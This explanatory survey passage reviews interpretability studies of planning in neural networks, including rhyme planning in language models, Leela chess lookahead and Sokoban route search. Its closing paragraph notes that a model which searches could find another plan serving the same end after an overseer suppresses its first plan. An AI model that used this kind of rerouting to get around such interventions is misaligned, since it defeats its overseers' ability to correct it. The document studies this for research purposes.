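Qwen3 seems to look up its rhyme mostly near the end of the line. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the features for "near the end of a line" after only three tokens, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens early. Sometimes they kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing these features made all but the smallest model rhyme less than 20% of the time, even on couplets they had completed correctly before. A model that looks up the sound only at this stage can still adapt its last few words, but it can't have chosen the beginning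 of the line to suit the rhyme. This account fits the finding in *Where's the Plan?* that most models keep relying on the rhyme word itself.

Such a model could still meet Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions, because the sound at the end of the first line helps cause both the rhyme and the words just before it.

One could tell the two accounts apart by stopping the model from reading the first line or the line break at a single word in the middle of the second line, then allowing it again from the next word on. If the model works out the rhyme again at each word, only the word it chooses at that point should fit less well. If it has already copied a plan into the second line, that word should still fit.

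### Base and instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests and give useful answers. It could strengthen planning, since it can reward a good reply as a whole. Comparisons of the same models before and after this training give mixed results on whether it does.

Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on their measures of planning in verse. These models also rhymed more often, and the measures rise with rhyming ability, so instruction tuning may have improved rhyming in general. Instruction-tuned models responded more strongly to steering on questions that either of two nouns could answer, but there was no consistent pattern on questions that clearly suggested one noun.

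In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, the base versions of Qwen3 were slightly better at choosing "an", while the instruction-tuned versions were much better at choosing "is" before "1". They attribute this to the training data. Completing a description resembles ordinary text, whereas the number task involves arithmetic, which Qwen's developers emphasised in instruction tuning.

Nainani and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma-2-2B the 24 programming tasks that they had labelled as planning or improvisation for the instruction-tuned version. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But the planning tasks may also have been harder in other ways, and the instruction-tuned model's perfect score means little because the team had selected tasks it could solve.

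The base model's mistakes are more informative. One task was to calculate tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The correct formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Where the instruction-tuned model had features promoting only the "2", the base model also had features promoting a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula containing one. When the team suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula. In another task, the instruction-tuned model prepared to sort a list of digits, while the base model had features for "max" and never sorted them. Nainani and colleagues therefore suggest that instruction tuning helps a model settle on the right plan, but that the model could already plan before tuning.

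## Testing whether several continuations are held and compared

Nainani and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning helps a model settle on the right plan. If so, the model must have had more than one plan available. But a model can represent two continuations without comparing them.

### Three ways to leave an ending open

At the line break of the carrot couplet, a model might leave its ending open in any of three ways:

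- **Uncertainty.** The hidden state encodes only general information, such as the sound "-abbit" and the subject of food. Several words fit, and the model picks one when it reaches the end.
- **Several candidates.** The hidden state contains separate representations of "rabbit" and "habit". Their strengths depend on how well each word goes with the first line.
- **Comparison.** The model also works out what kind of line each word would lead to, and this affects which word it chooses.

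Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break helps to separate the first of these from the other two:

| Intervention | Uncertainty | Several candidates | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress "rabbit" at the line break | Little effect, since the word isn't represented there | "Habit" takes over, and earlier words may change to suit it | "Habit" takes over, and earlier words may change to suit it |
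| Make "rabbit" lead to a worse result without changing its initial appeal | No effect | No effect | The model may switch to "habit" |

The finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku fits the last two columns, because both words had their own features before anyone intervened. This is good evidence that Claude held two candidates for this couplet. But "habit" would have taken over whether the model had compared two possible lines or only had a weaker association with that word.

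Suppressing "habit" alone would test whether the two candidates compete. If they do, the "rabbit" features should become stronger. Researchers would have to measure the features rather than the output probabilities, which add up to 1, so removing one word always raises the others. Even then, competition would show only that the stronger candidate inhibits the weaker one, and that candidate could still be stronger because of association.

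### Reducing hidden states to codes

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues looked for alternatives without using probes or features. They trained small transformers, most with the 12-layer architecture of the smallest GPT-3, and measured how much the hidden states for a prompt have in common with what comes later. The method has four steps:

1. **Collect the states.** They take the prompt's hidden states from every layer except the last. In one task, this comes to about 590,000 numbers per prompt.
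2. **Compress them.** An auxiliary network, called a vector-quantised autoencoder, reduces these numbers to one of 256 codes and then tries to reconstruct the original states from the code alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises codes that are too similar or go unused.
3. **Compress what comes later.** A separate autoencoder assigns one of 64 codes to the last-layer hidden state at each position where the model writes a token.
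4. **Count pairs.** Over many texts, they count how often each prompt code A occurs together with each later code B, and calculate the mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. Mutual information is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other. Suppose each side has only two codes, both equally common. If the codes always match, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they match 75% of the time, it is about 0.19 bits, and if they match half the time, it is zero.

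The raw values depend on the number of codes, so the team divides each value by the largest one in the same experiment and compares positions only within the same task. On artificial data with known mutual information, the method ranked the cases correctly.

Neither autoencoder learns to predict one set of states from the other, so neither can learn the link between ponds and ducks, as a probe might. But the final count would still pick up that link. If one code stood for prompts about ponds and another for writing "duck", the two would often occur together even if the model had not prepared the word.

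The codes also lose a lot of detail. For the task with 590,000 numbers, the average reconstruction error was 75% of the size of the original states. A low value may therefore mean that the compression removed the relevant information.

### How far ahead, and along how many paths

One task used an artificial grammar whose sentences have 16 to 67 tokens. The prompt shared the most information with the first token the model wrote. Ten tokens later, the shared information had fallen to about a fifth of that amount. A model with more than 300 million parameters showed the same rapid decline.

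In the other main task, the model sees a shuffled list of connections between numbered nodes and must write a path from node 1 to node 2. The path has two nodes between the start and the goal in the short version and four in the long version. In this task, the shared information did not fall steadily. In the short version, the states from the prompt shared more information with the second middle node than with the first, although the model writes the first earlier.

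Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal. A simpler explanation is that the prompt lists a direct connection between the second middle node and the goal, which a model could pick up by attending to node 2, without working out any path.

To test whether the model holds alternatives, the team gave every graph two correct paths and at least one decoy that starts at node 1 but never reaches the goal. The paths share no middle nodes. Using only the problems the model solved, they compared how much information the prompt states shared with the correct path the model did not use and how much they shared with a decoy.

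| Task and training | Unused correct path ÷ decoy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Short, next token only | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short, several tokens at once | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long, next token only | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long, several tokens at once | 1.82 | 85% |

A ratio above 1 means the states contain more information about the correct path the model didn't take than about a path that leads nowhere. All four ratios are above 1, so the models stored more than the answer they were about to give. The team found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training.

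We can't tell from the ratios how much information there was. A ratio of 7.6 could come from 0.76 bits against 0.1, or from 0.076 against 0.01. The fall from the short task to the long one is also hard to interpret, because the team encoded whole paths in the short task but averaged over separate nodes in the long one. The 60% score on the long task is unimpressive, because a model that picked one of the three main routes at random, and could then follow it, would reach the goal two times in three.

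All of this evidence is correlational, because Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not change any hidden states. They also say they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. A model that traced connections back from the goal would mark both correct paths and neither decoy, even if it then took whichever path it found first. To show that the unused path matters, researchers could erase its representation and see whether the model becomes more likely to take the chosen path, or erase the chosen path's representation and see whether the model switches.

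The team did not run this test for alternatives on ordinary language. On web text, they examined only which earlier hidden states were informative about the next token, and found that the most recent positions and the last layers were the most informative.

### Two lines of play in chess

Researchers can check the consequences of a choice more easily in games, where the rules determine what each move leads to. The networks in the following studies play games rather than predict text. One receives a chess position and gives a probability for every legal move, and the other moves a figure around a grid.

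The chess network Leela treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token, so researchers can examine the hidden state on a particular square. Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the one the player makes after the opponent's reply.

For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board on which the right move was no longer best. They then patched hidden states from the altered board into the original run, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in layer 10, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square lowered them by only 0.55. A probe also identified where the third move would land in 92% of puzzles,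 compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

This shows lookahead along one line. Cruz searched 4 million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and had a clear follow-up to both, and found only 609.

Cruz patched the square of the third move in one line and measured the effect on the first move. This often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as we would expect if its choice depends on where each line leads. An attention head that carries information from the third move back to the first appeared to do so separately for each line.

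If the network scores each first move partly by its consequences, converting the scores to probabilities completes the comparison between the two lines, so the network doesn't need a special component to compare them. The important evidence is that the consequences affect the scores.

The effect varied between types of puzzle, and the groups shown in detail contained only 36 to 111 puzzles each. Cruz also says the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Leela might have learned that certain arrangements of pieces make a move promising, and patching the third square would disturb such a pattern too.

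A network can also compute the better option at an intermediate layer and then output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela would have made at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. Most of these solutions required a sacrifice. On these puzzles, Jenner and colleagues' tests still showed that the later moves were represented and causally important, although the effects were somewhat smaller.

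Leela's later layers increasingly favoured cautious play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered against this tendency, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. When given the board after the right move and the board after its own choice, Leela also rated the player's chances higher after the right move in 97% of cases. A wrong choice therefore doesn't prove that a network failed to compute the consequences.

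### Two routes in Sokoban

The Sokoban studies examined a small recurrent network, which keeps its hidden state from one move to the next and runs its three layers three times per move. Bush and colleagues trained probes to read which way the network would next push a box from each square of the grid. Together, these readings trace the routes the network will use.

To test whether the network follows these routes, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. They steered the hidden states to represent the short route as unused and the first step as leading to the long route. In the most responsive layer, the figure took the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% with random directions. Steering a box's route worked in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% with random directions. Each percentage is based on 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

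This is strong evidence that the represented route guides the network's behaviour. The evidence that the network evaluates routes is weaker. It consists of examples in which the readings first show an appealing route that turns out to be blocked, and then a longer one that works. Bush and colleagues call these examples suggestive. The steering experiment doesn't strengthen the evidence for evaluation, because it changed the plan directly and not the consequences of following it.

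*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a search as a process that generates several plans, evaluates their outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan that predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy and affected the network's actions. They did not find several plans held at once, or any representation of how good each plan was. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

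*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same group, found part of what was missing. The researchers examined the network's units directly instead of training probes. Some units become active on a square when a box will be pushed from it in a certain direction. The network uses these units to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

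The team then built a level with two equally good routes for one box: right then down, or down then right. Both routes were active at first. Within two moves, the slightly stronger one switched off the other through connections that make competing directions inhibit each other. When the team removed those connections, both routes stayed active. This shows competing plans more directly than the "rabbit" and "habit" result does, because the team identified the connections that make the choice and showed what happens without them.

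Whether the network compares consequences is less clear. A wall at the end of a route produces negative activity that spreads back along the route and removes it, so a bad outcome can affect an earlier choice. But a route's activity doesn't record its length, even though the reward in training falls with every step. Shorter routes usually win because they connect the box to the target sooner, so the network appears to compare lengths when it doesn't. The team used this difference in timing to make the network take the longer of two routes.

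Training also encouraged these networks to learn comparison more than pretraining encourages a language model to. Leela learned to match the moves that a separate search program chose after exploring many lines, and the Sokoban network received rewards that depended on its own actions. The Sokoban network can even walk in circles before it pushes a box, which gives it more time to compute. The results show that networks can learn to hold several plans and choose between them, but they don't show that next-token prediction teaches this.

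### Changing where a candidate leads

To show that a language model compares possible continuations, researchers would have to change the consequences of one candidate, keep its initial appeal the same, and see whether the model's choice changes. The carrot experiment changed the candidates rather than their consequences. The experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant" changed a result, but it followed a single chain of facts, with no alternative to compare.

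A suitable test could use the same couplet with some artificial rules. The prompt might say that "rabbit" is a blue word and "habit" a green word, that blue words earn 3 points and green words 5, and that the second line should end on the word that earns more. The model has to write the line immediately, without any reasoning first. Researchers could then proceed as follows:

1. Leave out the instruction to earn points, and check that changing the values doesn't affect how often the model ends on "rabbit". This confirms that its initial appeal has stayed the same.
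2. Restore the instruction and raise the value of blue words from 3 to 4. A model that compares the two should still choose "habit".
3. Raise the value to 7. The model should now switch to "rabbit", although nothing about "habit" has changed.
4. Keep the prompt with the value of 3, but patch in the hidden states for the value from the run with 7. At the line break, check whether the "rabbit" representation becomes stronger before the model has written a word of the second line.

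If the model compares the two words, its choice should switch when one word's value passes the other's. If it favoured words with good consequences without comparing them, raising the value of "rabbit" from 3 to 4 would already make "rabbit" more likely, and the other word's value would make no difference. The test also uses points because, if the rules instead named a required result that only one word could reach, the model could trace back from that result and never evaluate the alternative, as the path-finding models may have done.

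The colours add an intermediate step so that the model can't simply choose the word next to the larger number, but they also make the task harder. A model might fail because it can't complete two lookups and a comparison in the layers available, even if it compares simpler options. It might also complete them and still write "rabbit" because of the carrot, much as Leela can find a winning sacrifice and still play a safer move. Reading the intermediate layers could help tell these failures apart.

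A positive result would show that the model can compare endings when prompted to. To test whether it does so in ordinary verse, researchers would need consequences that arise naturally, such as a third line that is easy to write after one ending and hard after the other.

### Whether planning requires alternatives

People often plan with only one goal in mind. Someone who wants bread from a bakery that doesn't take cards may bring cash without thinking of another shop or another way to pay. The later purchase explains bringing the cash, and this is enough for us to call it planning. Similarly, under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, a model that writes "an" because "accountant" is coming doesn't also need to have represented "bookkeeper" to count as planning.

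The argument for requiring alternatives is that planning usually involves choosing between them. A system that always produces the same plan in the same situation, and never represents any other, may have learned a fixed response with several steps. In automated planning and game programs, the difficult part is finding a good sequence of actions among many bad ones, and a definition that doesn't require alternatives leaves that part out.

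However, a planner does not have to hold its alternatives at the same time. A person may think of one route, notice that the road is closed, and only then think of another. Bush and colleagues' three requirements allow for this, since a network can form a plan, predict that it will fail and replace it. Their blocked-route example would qualify even if the network never represented two routes together. A test that looks for two candidates at a single position would miss this kind of planning.

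It therefore seems better to distinguish a plan from a search, and to accept that a model can plan without considering alternatives. The distinction also matters for oversight. Removing a model's only stored plan should leave it to improvise, whereas a model that searches may find another plan that serves the same end. An overseer who suppressed the first plan could not then assume that the behaviour would stop.
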